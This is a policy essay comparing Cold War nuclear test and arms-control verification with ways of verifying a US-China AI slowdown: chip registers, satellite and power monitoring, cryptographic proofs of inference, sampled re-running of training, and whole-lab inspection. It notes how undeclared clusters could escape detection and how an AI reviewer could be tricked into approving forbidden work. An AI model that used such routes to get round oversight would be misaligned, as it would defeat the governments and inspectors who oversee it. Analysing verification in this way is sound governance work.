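RAND sees the same danger in AI, because a government that trusts its models more will use them in more important military systems. Sharing safety technology is also harder with AI, because techniques such as RLHF can make a model more capable, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. RAND also cites mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which has inspired more efficient designs in a few cases. Such designs would be especially useful to Chinese developers short of chips. The closest AI equivalent of an early PAL would therefore be something outside the model, such as a switch that cuts off its network access.

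### Measuring each other's explosions

In 1974 the two countries signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons (the force of 150,000 tons of TNT). Both said they would respect the limit, but neither ratified the treaty, and American officials complained that they could not measure Soviet tests accurately enough from abroad. The State Department estimated that a Soviet test of 150 kilotons could look like anything from 75 to 300 kilotons.

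The physicist Frederick Lamb (1988), in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*, describes three ways to measure an explosion's yield, meaning the energy it releases. They differ greatly in what else they reveal:

| Method | What the visitor measures | What else the visitor could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Radiochemical | Materials left by the nuclear reactions | The bomb's design and performance |
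| Hydrodynamic | The shock wave in the rock close to the bomb | Test preparations, the bomb's container and its electrical signals |
| Seismic | Tremors, often thousands of kilometres away | Very little |

Governments usually ruled out the first method for treaties because it revealed too much. The Soviet Union preferred the third. The Reagan administration wanted a version of the second called CORRTEX, which required a cable within 10 or 15 yards of the blast, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987).

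CORRTEX equipment sends electrical pulses down the cable and times their return. The shock wave crushes the cable as it travels outwards, so each pulse has less cable to travel and returns sooner. The times show how fast the shock wave is moving, and a larger explosion produces a faster wave. Soviet officials had objected that such close access might let Americans spy on their nuclear secrets. They dropped the objection in December 1987 and agreed to joint experiments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*.

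Each country sent 20 experts to the other's test site in January 1988. The two countries needed an agreement of 105 single-spaced pages, including its annex, for just two explosions, while Altman wants a deal on AI between Trump and Xi to fit on one page. The US-Soviet agreement allowed each side to put sensing cables in the hole that held the bomb and in a second hole nearby, and to use recordings from five seismic stations in each country.

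American transport aircraft carried the equipment to the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, in Central Asia. One shipment of CORRTEX equipment weighed 130,000 pounds, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site*. The Soviet hosts invited the Americans to drill with their own rig, a gesture that American participants often mentioned to reporters (the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*).

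According to Lamb, the hosts had three main worries. Foreign staff would be on the site for about ten weeks and could watch the preparations. They would have to examine the outside of the canister that held the bomb, which could reveal the design of some unusual weapons. The cable would also tend to pick up the electromagnetic pulse from the explosion, and a detailed analysis of that pulse would have revealed how the bomb was designed and how well it had worked.

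Engineers could reduce the third risk by building recorders that did not capture the sensitive part of the signal and enclosing them in metal cages that block electromagnetic waves. The Americans had designed CORRTEX this way and could insist that Soviet equipment in Nevada meet the same standard.

As seven Soviet scientists watched the countdown in Nevada on 17 August 1988, Siegfried Hecker, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, worried that the American bomb might fizzle, according to Discover's *Testing Nuclear Weapons is More Important Than Ever*. No shielding could have hidden a failure, and the Soviet Union would have learned something about the reliability of American weapons that no agreement required Washington to disclose.

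The second explosion followed at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Besides the measurements, each side gave the other the yields and seismic records of five of its earlier tests, and information about the rock at the test sites. Each side's scientists also learned how the other country ran a test, but they did not exchange bomb designs.

Secrecy probably made the experiment less informative. The Soviet Union first suggested that each country explode its own bomb at the other's site, so that the visitors could compare their measurements with what they knew of the bomb. Instead, each country exploded its bomb at its own site. The visitors had no independent figure for the yield, so both sides agreed to treat the reading from the cable in the bomb's own hole as correct.

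The Nevada result also raised doubts about CORRTEX's accuracy. Lamb cited press reports that the expected yield was about 140 kilotons, which American seismic data supported, but the two American cable readings were slightly above 150 and slightly above 160. Lamb calculated that if the true yield was 140 and CORRTEX was as accurate as the State Department claimed, the chance of two readings that high was about one in 300. An American statement on the day of the Soviet test (Reagan Library, 1988) nevertheless said the experiments had demonstrated the method's "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness", though the evidence for its nonintrusiveness was better than the evidence for its effectiveness.

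The countries ratified the treaty in 1990, sixteen years after signing it. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* quotes Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, as later saying that the main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists, rather than any monitoring procedure.

### Counting missiles without seeing the warheads

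The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two governments exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and bases, with photographs and dimensions. Inspectors then visited the sites to check the lists and watched the missiles being destroyed. By mid-1991 the two countries had eliminated 2,692 missiles.

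The treaty did not require the two countries to eliminate the warheads. Its protocol on elimination let the owner remove the nuclear device and the guidance equipment before destroying a missile, so inspectors could confirm that the missile was gone without learning about its most secret parts.

A factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, was harder to monitor because it had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still made the SS-25, a longer-range missile with a very similar first stage. The treaty let American inspectors live beside the factory and check what came out of its gates. They measured vehicles large enough to carry an SS-20, used an X-ray machine to check the size of the second stage, and could have up to eight missile containers opened each year. They had no right to roam the production halls. Soviet inspectors similarly monitored a privately owned rocket-motor plant in Utah.

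The two missiles also differed in their number of warheads. The SS-20 carried three and the SS-25 one, so inspectors could tell them apart by holding a neutron detector near the closed container.

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, limited long-range weapons and assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile. Inspectors could pick a missile at a base and look at its front end to check that it carried no more than that number. The host could cover the warheads first, as long as the inspectors could still count them. If the host said a covered object was not a warhead, inspectors could check it for neutrons.

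START also required the two countries to share something more revealing: the measurements a missile transmits during a test flight, such as its acceleration and fuel use. The treaty generally banned them from encrypting these signals and required them to hand over recordings, which the other side could use to work out how much weight the missile could carry. This performance data was valuable military information, but it did not show how to manufacture the engines.

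### Confirming a warhead without showing its design

Counting covered objects does not prove that each one is a real warhead. Under a treaty that required countries to dismantle warheads, a country could cheat by handing over dummies and keeping the real ones. Inspectors could identify plutonium by its radiation, but a detailed measurement might also reveal how much there was and how the designers had arranged it. According to R&D World, confirming a warhead's attributes can expose critical design information.

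Scientists designed information barriers to solve this problem. A computer inside a sealed box takes the full measurement, compares it with limits that both sides have agreed on, and shows only a green or red light. For example, a green light might tell the inspector that an object contains more than 2 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium, but not whether it contains 3 kilograms or 5. American scientists demonstrated such a system to Russian visitors at Los Alamos in 2000.

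The two sides have to fix the limits in advance, because an inspector who could choose a new limit after each yes-or-no answer could closely estimate the mass. If the inspector knew that the mass was below 8 kilograms, each answer could halve the range, and ten answers would leave a range about 8 grams wide.

Another approach compares the object with a warhead that both sides already accept as genuine. In CONFIDANTE, a method developed by the physicist Peter Marleau at Sandia National Laboratories, a detector sits between the two objects inside a rotating mask. Wherever the mask lets through neutrons from one side, it blocks them from the other. If the objects are identical, their signals cancel out and the count stays steady as the mask turns, so the inspector gets no image of either object.

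Both parties need to trust the inspection machine. The host fears that it secretly records the design, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to show a passing result. One remedy is to build several identical machines, choose one at random for the inspection and let the suspicious party take another apart. The Open Skies Treaty dealt with a similar fear by letting the observed country inspect the foreign aircraft before a flight or supply its own aircraft.

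The United States and Britain have tested such methods on real warheads. Their 1958 defence agreement allows them to exchange classified nuclear information, so a prototype that reveals some to the other country does no harm, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (2017). The American and British AI institutes could likewise test verification tools together before anyone proposed them to China. But no treaty has yet used an information barrier to confirm that a country dismantled its warheads, even though warheads hardly change and researchers have worked on the problem for decades.

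### What an inspector could count in AI

The nuclear comparison works best for hardware. AI chips are physical objects with serial numbers, and an inspector can count them without knowing what any model has learned. The count also sets an upper limit on the computing a developer could have done. For example, a data centre with 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second can do at most about 2.6 × 10^26 operations in 30 days. Two governments could write a number like this into a treaty, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests.

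Electricity use is like the seismic evidence because outsiders can measure it from a distance. Those 100,000 chips would need more than 100 megawatts, which is hard to hide from anyone who can see the power lines and cooling equipment. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which OpenAI suggested as a model for an AI body, also spends much of its effort accounting for physical material.

The comparison is imperfect even here. The INF Treaty banned every missile of certain types, so finding one was enough to prove a violation. A chip can be used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions, and counting chips or metering their electricity doesn't reliably show which. Chips are also much smaller than missiles and easier to scatter. And as developers improve their methods, the same number of chips can produce a more capable model, whereas the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests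 allowed the same size of explosion in 1990 as in 1974.

An information barrier could help verify some claims about software. A program could examine a developer's private records and report only whether a training run had stayed below an agreed limit. But many of the questions in a slowdown would be less precise.

### Where the thing to be checked is the secret

Suppose two countries agree to stop research that makes models better at designing their successors, but allow research on safety. An inspector finds an experiment that rewards a model for spotting errors in code. The company says it is building a monitor to catch dangerous behaviour by other models. The experiment could also produce a better AI programmer, which could help design the next model.

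To judge the company's explanation, the inspector would have to read the reward program, look at the training data and see what the company did with the result. Those are trade secrets, but if the company covered them up, the inspector would have nothing to inspect. The inspectors at Votkinsk could tell a banned missile from a permitted one by its size, but banned and permitted AI research may use the same computers, code and staff, and differ only in what the company intends to do next.

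An information barrier would not help much either, because somebody has to specify in advance what counts as a violation. Scientists can do this for plutonium because they know what radiation to expect, but nobody has a comparable list of signs for kinds of research that do not exist yet. An AI system could read the records in the inspector's place and report only a verdict, but both countries would then have to trust its judgement on the questions they disagree about.

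What inspectors remember also matters more in AI than it did with missiles. An American inspector who remembered the length of a Soviet missile could not build one from that, and the United States already had plenty of missiles. An inspector in an AI laboratory could learn something useful that fits in a single sentence, such as which experiments had failed. This is the main difficulty with whole-lab inspection, which would open companies' internal records to foreign inspectors.

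Mikhailov's praise for personal contact may therefore apply less well to AI. American and Soviet physicists could become friends while a canister, a metal cage and 105 pages of rules protected what each side most wanted to hide. In AI, the most useful secrets are often things researchers could explain in conversation.

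## Could a slowdown be verified without exposing trade secrets?

Two governments could check a limit on the size of AI training runs while learning fairly little about how each other's companies train models. They can't yet check a limit on AI research in the same way, because inspectors would have to read much of what the companies keep secret. A slowdown would probably need both limits, since better methods let a company do more with the same chips.

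Neither government is likely to take the other's word. Researchers have proposed counting chips, using devices or cryptography to confirm that a company followed a rule without revealing its trade secrets, and placing foreign inspectors inside companies.

### Finding the chips

Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that governments could therefore track every new chip from the factory to a registered data centre.

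Chips already in use are harder to find. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That estimate relies on public information, and a government that could demand sales records would do better. Fewer chips have been traced to a location. Epoch AI had located the data centres housing only about 15% of the total, though it was looking only for large ones.

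Satellites can find a large data centre by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and could fit in a building of 2,000 square metres. But it needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look out of place on a building that small. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment similar to that on the roof of a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four of the smaller ones.

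Electricity records have a similar limit. A utility would notice a steady load of 10 megawatts, but paper mills, smelters and cryptocurrency miners also use power around the clock. A data centre using less than that would not stand out among millions of ordinary commercial customers.

These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government were hiding one, Koopmanschap and Barten think the other side could not rule out a secret facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although a site near the top of that range would be hard to hide. Intelligence agencies may have better methods than those described in public research.

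### The limits in the MIRI agreement

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, have drafted an agreement based on chip counts. It would halt the development of more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades, so it goes well beyond a slowdown. But it sets out limits and checks in unusual detail. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, summarise the plan, and the full 2025 text contains the draft articles. The limits count FLOP, the arithmetic operations a computer performs during training:

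| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Inspectors must approve and may monitor it |
| Training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Linking chips with more capacity than 16 H100s | Only in a declared facility |

The main limit is below the level of some models from 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

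Each country would have 120 days to give a joint technical body a register of its larger clusters, including the location, type and number of chips and how they connect. The country would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The United States and China would run the council overseeing this body, and each could veto its decisions.

The paper uses a figure of 16 H100s because a cluster of that size would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. On the same assumptions, an undeclared cluster of 1,000 H100s, which satellites would probably miss, could pass the 10^24 limit in under 12 days, and one of 10,000 in little more than a day. The agreement therefore depends on each government searching thoroughly for undeclared clusters at home, and each would have reason to doubt that the other had done so.

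Better methods would also make the limit less effective over time. According to Scher and colleagues, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, a model that now takes 10^24 FLOP to train would take about 4 × 10^22, which 16 H100s could provide in four weeks. The agreement would therefore restrict research as well as training.

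### What the chip checks reveal

A rival could use the register to estimate a company's computing budget but not to learn its training methods. Governments might worry more about their military data centres. The draft would allow more automated checks at sensitive sites and give foreign inspectors less access to them.

Some checks on how companies use their chips would also reveal few trade secrets. With the methods of 2025, chips must exchange far more data to train a model than to answer users' questions. Slow connections between chips would therefore let a company run its existing models but not train large new ones. An inspector could check the cables without reading any code.

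The draft would require much more for permitted training runs above 10^22 FLOP. The technical body would see all the training code and data, and on-site American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing. The company could use only techniques on an approved list, so it would have to disclose a private method to the body or do without it. Inspectors could not take away data or storage devices, and a log would record what they opened. But the technical body could ask for copies of the model, including the finished one.

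Those copies might be worth little, because the models would be weaker than today's leading ones. The code is more sensitive, because it would probably use many of the same techniques as the company's frontier models. The agreement would also bar a rival from using those techniques in a larger training run, but the rival would still know them if the agreement collapsed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification "risks leaking sensitive information".

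Chip checks are least effective for monitoring research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half the new methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments on fewer than eight H100s, half the size of the smallest cluster the agreement would monitor. Researchers need more chips to find out whether an idea works at full scale, and inspectors could look for unfamiliar methods in those larger runs. Even so, the MIRI draft would also place American and Chinese auditors inside selected organisations, so companies would still have inspectors from a rival country on site.

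### Proof without disclosure

Privacy-preserving verification would let a company show that it had followed a rule without revealing its code, data or model. Like the information barriers used in inspecting nuclear warheads, it would give the inspector only a yes-or-no answer. Cryptography can sometimes do this without a machine that both sides have to trust.

Anthropic released a working example, FlashProve, in November 2026. The company first publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model's weights that it can't later match to different weights. When the model answers a question, the company calculates a proof that the answer came from running those weights. Anyone can check the proof against the commitment without seeing the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify "AI pacing requirements".

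For example, if an agreement froze the models that companies could offer, inspectors could use these proofs to confirm that a company's customers were still getting the frozen model. The proofs would not show whether the company was training a better model on other chips.

The proofs also require much more computing. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. If a company had to prove only one answer in every thousand, chosen at random by an inspector, its computing would rise by about 7–10%, so spot checks look practical. Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, which is a seventh the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro. In that test, one H100 produced proofs for 110 tokens a second, according to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026).

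Proofs that need less computation give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that checks traces of a model's internal activity, because two models that give sufficiently different answers must also differ internally. The method can expose a company that has substituted a noticeably different model. Some natural attempts at other kinds of cheating have failed against it, but its main guarantee does not cover them. Like FlashProve, it applies only to models that a company has already trained.

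### Checking a training run

Proving an entire training run is much harder. Even if FlashProve's overhead applied to training, fully proving a run on 100,000 chips would take as much computing as 7 to 9.5 million chips could do in the same time, which is more than a third of the world's supply. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a 2023 judgement that such proofs are too inefficient for training on this scale.

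Inspectors could check a training run by repeating samples of it. During training, the company would regularly save a copy of the model and record a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each copy. An inspector would later pick a short stretch of the run at random, start from the saved copy, repeat the declared steps and see whether the result matched the next copy. If the company had faked 1% of the stretches, an inspector who repeated 300 stretches chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of catching it.

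But repeating the steps requires the model, the code and the data, so the 2023 proposal would use a neutral group of computers that both sides trusted. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a similar check inside a sealed area of a processor. The processor confirms the hashes, repeats a small part of the training and, allowing for tiny numerical differences, returns only "pass" or "fail". Both countries would still have to trust the processor.

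A company could report one training run honestly and hide another. Inspectors could check for hidden runs by comparing the declared jobs with all the computing the cluster could have done. If its chips could have performed 100 units of work in a month and the declared jobs used 98, the company had at most two units left for anything forbidden. The survey describes a proposed device for this, a small processor beside each AI chip that would count the chip's operations and erase its own secret keys if somebody opened it.

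*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record fingerprints of everything that enters and leaves a cluster, without relying on a processor that both sides trust. This removes an important obstacle, but inspectors would still need other tools to work out from these fingerprints whether the computing had complied with an agreement.

The inspected state would control the buildings that house the chips, and might tamper with the devices. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that chips able to withstand secret tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop. Its hopeful estimate for retrofitting existing chips is another one or two years. Less secure versions might be ready within months. Until secure enough versions exist, the draft proposes relying on inspectors in the data centres, or switching off chips whose use could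 not be verified.

The rule also has to be precise enough for a machine to apply, and a limit on research would be hard to define that precisely. Scher suggests that an AI system could review a company's code and experiment records and report only findings such as the use of a new training algorithm. Inspectors would have to be sure that the system had seen all the code and that nobody had tricked it into approving something forbidden. Even a report that limited would tell a rival that the company had discovered something new.

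### Inspectors inside the laboratory

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, August 2026) proposes a way to begin without waiting for these inventions. Under "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would have broad physical access to each other's frontier AI companies, and read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. Choussat and Khoja work at the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation.

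The inspectors would know about as much as a company's head of security but could not change anything. Companies already do much of the monitoring: they log their experiments and, according to Choussat and Khoja, most record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could question staff and use AI agents to search the records for possible violations. Choussat and Khoja would allow either the company's own agents or trusted outside ones, but the outside ones seem much safer because a company could influence what its own agents reported.

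With this access, inspectors could enforce rules they couldn't enforce by counting chips. To prevent AI systems from designing ever better successors by themselves, inspectors could examine the jobs using the most computing power and check whether each was for capabilities research. They could also limit how long AI agents worked without a person involved, and stop them from starting training runs or approving releases.

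Inspectors could also help enforce limits on post-training, the stage in which a developer improves a model after its initial training on large amounts of data. They would measure how much each round improved the model and check which skills the training data was meant to teach. A government could then allow training that made a model safer or better at medicine, but forbid training that made it better at programming.

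Inspectors would still have to judge what a piece of work was for, but they would have far more evidence than a device could give them. If a company said that an experiment on finding errors in code was meant to produce a safety monitor, the inspectors could read the messages that proposed it and question the engineers. A company that wanted to deceive them would have to keep its real purpose out of those records.

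A lab could also do the forbidden work somewhere else, so whole-lab inspection depends on finding the chips too. Choussat and Khoja expect audits of chip suppliers to let the two countries "confidently measure" how many chips exist, which is more optimistic than the evidence allows. That seems achievable for new chips, but less so for the million or so existing ones that researchers can't account for.

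Insiders could help expose a secret site. Scher counts whistleblowers among the most effective sources and thinks governments could easily start using them. He points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A whistleblower can reveal a violation without giving a foreign government all of the company's files. But a lack of whistleblowers doesn't prove that there are no violations.

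### The argument that secrets leak anyway

Choussat and Khoja accept that their plan would open AI companies to auditors from a competing country. They argue that this would not be "much of a change from the status quo", because states can already steal the same secrets. Employees change jobs, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on internal chat systems. Foreign governments can bribe or threaten insiders, and hackers can get in through faulty software or compromised equipment. They say that if a country raced ahead, its secrets would soon leak and its rival would catch up.

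The argument seems to have drawn little published criticism and has some support. Scher also thinks company security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state. He adds that training secrets are hard to protect because they are often small pieces of knowledge.

However, a spy usually learns only part of what a company knows, and learns it late. Scher notes that stolen secrets may lag behind the frontier. Somebody who steals a training program may not know which settings the company has since changed, or why it abandoned the previous version. An inspector with access to the whole lab could look up the failed experiments, ask an engineer to explain them and return the next week for new results, so the inspector's knowledge would not lag.

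The record of copying also suggests that important methods have stayed secret, since Chinese laboratories would need American models' answers less if they already had the methods used to build those models. This isn't conclusive, because the laboratories are short of chips and might not be able to fully use a stolen method. A government might also have stolen secrets without passing them on to its companies.

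If each country's spies could already see everything important in the other's laboratories, they could tell whether the other was cheating, and there would be little need for inspectors. A defender of the proposal could reply that spies may find a violation but can't show that there are none, because that requires complete access. This is a good reason to have inspectors, but it means they would see a great deal that spies do not.

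A company that uses stolen files has to hide their origin and risks prosecution or sanctions, as the conviction of the former Google engineer Linwei Ding shows. A treaty would let inspectors learn the same things openly and lawfully. The agreement could forbid them to pass on what they learn, but an American company would find it almost impossible to prove that a Chinese laboratory's sudden improvement came from something an inspector said. A Chinese company would have the same difficulty with American inspectors.

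Security can also improve. Choussat and Khoja expect that protecting AI development against states would remain "enormously difficult" even after companies had fixed the obvious weaknesses, and they are probably right. But a company that made theft slower and less complete would still protect part of its lead. If a rival's inspectors could read everything, better security would still protect the company from others, but not from that rival.

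A French or Canadian developer would not receive the knowledge that American and Chinese inspectors gained, and could fall further behind if the inspectors shared it with companies in their own countries. Smaller American and Chinese companies outside the inspections might have the same problem. The inspectors' accounts and notes would also give a third country's spies new places to look for the secrets of several leading laboratories.

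The claim that little would be lost is convincing only if the rival state already has deep and continuous access, and outsiders cannot know whether it does. Even without that access, the proposal could be worthwhile, because a government that feared losing control of AI more than losing its lead might accept the exposure in exchange for a slowdown.

### What Anthropic's evaluators can see

Anthropic has already given access to outsiders who are not competitors. In an essay on 12 September 2026, Amodei promised independent evaluators permanent access, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026). A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had begun work. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year.

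In *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限*, IT之家 (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with that team. It does not pay METR, which refuses donations from AI companies and their employees. Critics still worried about conflicts of interest and wanted stronger government regulation.

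Anthropic is also working with the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it and talk directly to employees. It also says there are no standards yet for what they should see or how they should report it. A foreign inspectorate would need those standards in advance, because any refusal to show something could become a diplomatic dispute.

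METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's permission, but Anthropic can remove confidential information from the reports. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

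The removal of these findings from the public report is some evidence against the claim that secrets leak anyway, because Anthropic evidently thinks its competitors lack this information and would benefit from it. The evidence is limited, since a company has reasons to remove too much, and a public report reaches many developers that couldn't steal the information themselves. Still, the removed findings concerned the pace of automated research, which inspectors would need to examine in a slowdown.

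The arrangement works because METR doesn't build competing models and Anthropic can trust it to keep secrets. Readers have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing much of the evidence. The American public may accept that, but the Chinese government has little reason to rely on an American organisation working under an American company's rules. It would want its own people to see the evidence, and Anthropic would then be showing a rival state information it now removes from public reports.

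Even with deep access, both METR and Anthropic's researchers remained uncertain how to interpret much of the removed evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. If friendly evaluators can disagree with a company about this, American and Chinese inspectors would surely disagree about whether somebody had broken a ban.

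### How the approaches compare

| Approach | What it can detect | What it exposes | How soon it could start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Large undeclared data centres and some missing chips, but not what the chips are doing | The number, type and location of chips | Satellite checks at once; full registers about four months after an agreement |
| Privacy-preserving verification | Whether a declared computation followed a precise rule | Ideally only a yes or no | Proofs of which model gave an answer already work on a small scale; secure checks of frontier training are probably years away |
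| Whole-lab inspection | Forbidden training and research at declared companies | Almost everything in the company's records | Perhaps within months of an agreement |

The estimate for whole-lab inspection is the least certain. METR started about a month after Amodei's promise, but foreign inspectors would need visas, security checks and an agreed list of rooms and files.

Two governments that only wanted to limit the largest training runs could start by counting chips and restricting how the chips are connected. This would reveal little, although each government would have to accept that the other might have a hidden cluster. If they also wanted to stop AI systems from doing AI research, they would need something close to full inspections of labs, because no device can yet detect that research reliably.

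Choussat and Khoja would begin with human inspectors and use the time gained to develop better technical checks. Those checks could protect later discoveries, but the inspectors would still know the secrets they had already seen. Waiting for the technology instead would keep more secrets safe, but it would leave research unchecked for years. The MIRI researchers warn that monitoring becomes harder as AI grows more capable, so the delay might also make research harder to check.

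## Why might a rival refuse a sincere offer?

A government can believe that a rival's offer of cooperation is sincere and still refuse it, because the deal might help the rival more. Scholars of international relations call this a concern with relative gains. Usually the government also doubts that the offer is sincere, and people on both the American and Chinese sides have explained why they doubt the other's offers.

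### A small model of the leader's choice

A simple calculation shows how doubt and relative gains combine. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented.

Suppose a leading country is considering a safety agreement with the country behind it. If the follower keeps the agreement, the leader gains *r* from the lower risk they share. The leader puts the chance of that at *q*. To take part, it has to share knowledge that costs it *s* months of its lead, and it values each month at *v*. A fraction *p* of that loss would have happened anyway through leaks. The leader accepts if

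*q* · *r* > (1 − *p*) · *s* · *v*

The left side is the expected benefit and the right side is the cost of sharing. If *r* is 10 and *v* is 3, in the same arbitrary units, the results are:

| Months of lead given up (*s*) | Fraction that would have leaked anyway (*p*) | Cost to the leader | The leader accepts if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 6 | *q* is above 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | *q* is above 0.15 |
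| 4 | 0 | 12 | Never |

In the last case the leader refuses even if it is certain that the follower will keep its word, because it would lose 12 to gain 10. The claim that secrets leak anyway is about *p*, and it matters a great deal here.

The value of a month, *v*, measures how much the leader cares about relative gains. A leader that didn't mind being overtaken would have a *v* of zero and would accept any deal with some chance of working. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 would be "enormously advantageous" for the United States and its allies, which implies a very high *v*. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* implies a lower one by describing a contest in which "multiple winners coexist". ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of holding its view as a dogma and ignoring contrary evidence. People who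 agree about the dangers of AI can therefore disagree about whether a deal is worth making because they value a lead differently.

Among other simplifications, the model treats *q* and *s* as independent, but revealing more can make cheating harder. Suppose a deal without inspections would set the leader back one month. The leader puts *q* at 0.1 and refuses, because it needs 0.15. Admitting inspectors might set it back two months but also raise *q* to 0.5. The leader would then need only 0.3, so it would accept.

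The model also assumes a single exchange. If the leader shares one month's worth of knowledge at a time and stops when the follower cheats, it risks 1.5 at the first step instead of 6.

If the follower expects to close four months of the gap, and each month is worth 3 to it as well, it would reject even a freeze that both sides were certain to keep, because it would be giving up 12 to gain 10.

Finally, the model leaves out the danger of slowing down while the other side cheats. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. The leader would therefore need a higher *q* than the formula gives to agree to a slowdown.

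### China's grounds for suspicion

Chinese critics object above all to the restrictions on China proposed alongside American calls for a slowdown. In his essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that pacing AI globally would require cooperation with China. He also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on the use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He believed these measures would widen America's lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years" (quoted in People's Daily, 2026, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*).

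Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, called the two aims contradictory. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation would even look like if China had to work on frontier safety while the United States restricted China's computing power (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026).

Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". He also said all parties should work together on AI, so he was rejecting Amodei's terms rather than cooperation itself. The state-run *Global Times* was harsher, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" and saying its real aim was to curb China's AI development and exclude China from governing the technology, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

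Chinese scholars had questioned Anthropic's motives since June, when the company first argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing three days before making that argument, soon after investors valued it at $965 billion. A company that warns of its models' power also advertises them to investors. Five days after the warning, Anthropic released two new models. The Fudan researchers also found Anthropic vague about its own willingness to slow down.

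The timing of Anthropic's call for a slowdown is weak evidence of bad faith. A slowdown would reduce the growth investors were paying for, so it is an odd thing to request just before a stock market listing. Anthropic had also said that a pause by one company would achieve much less than a joint one, so releasing new models in the meantime is consistent with its position. The vagueness of the call is a better reason for doubt, because a rival cannot tell what Anthropic would give up.

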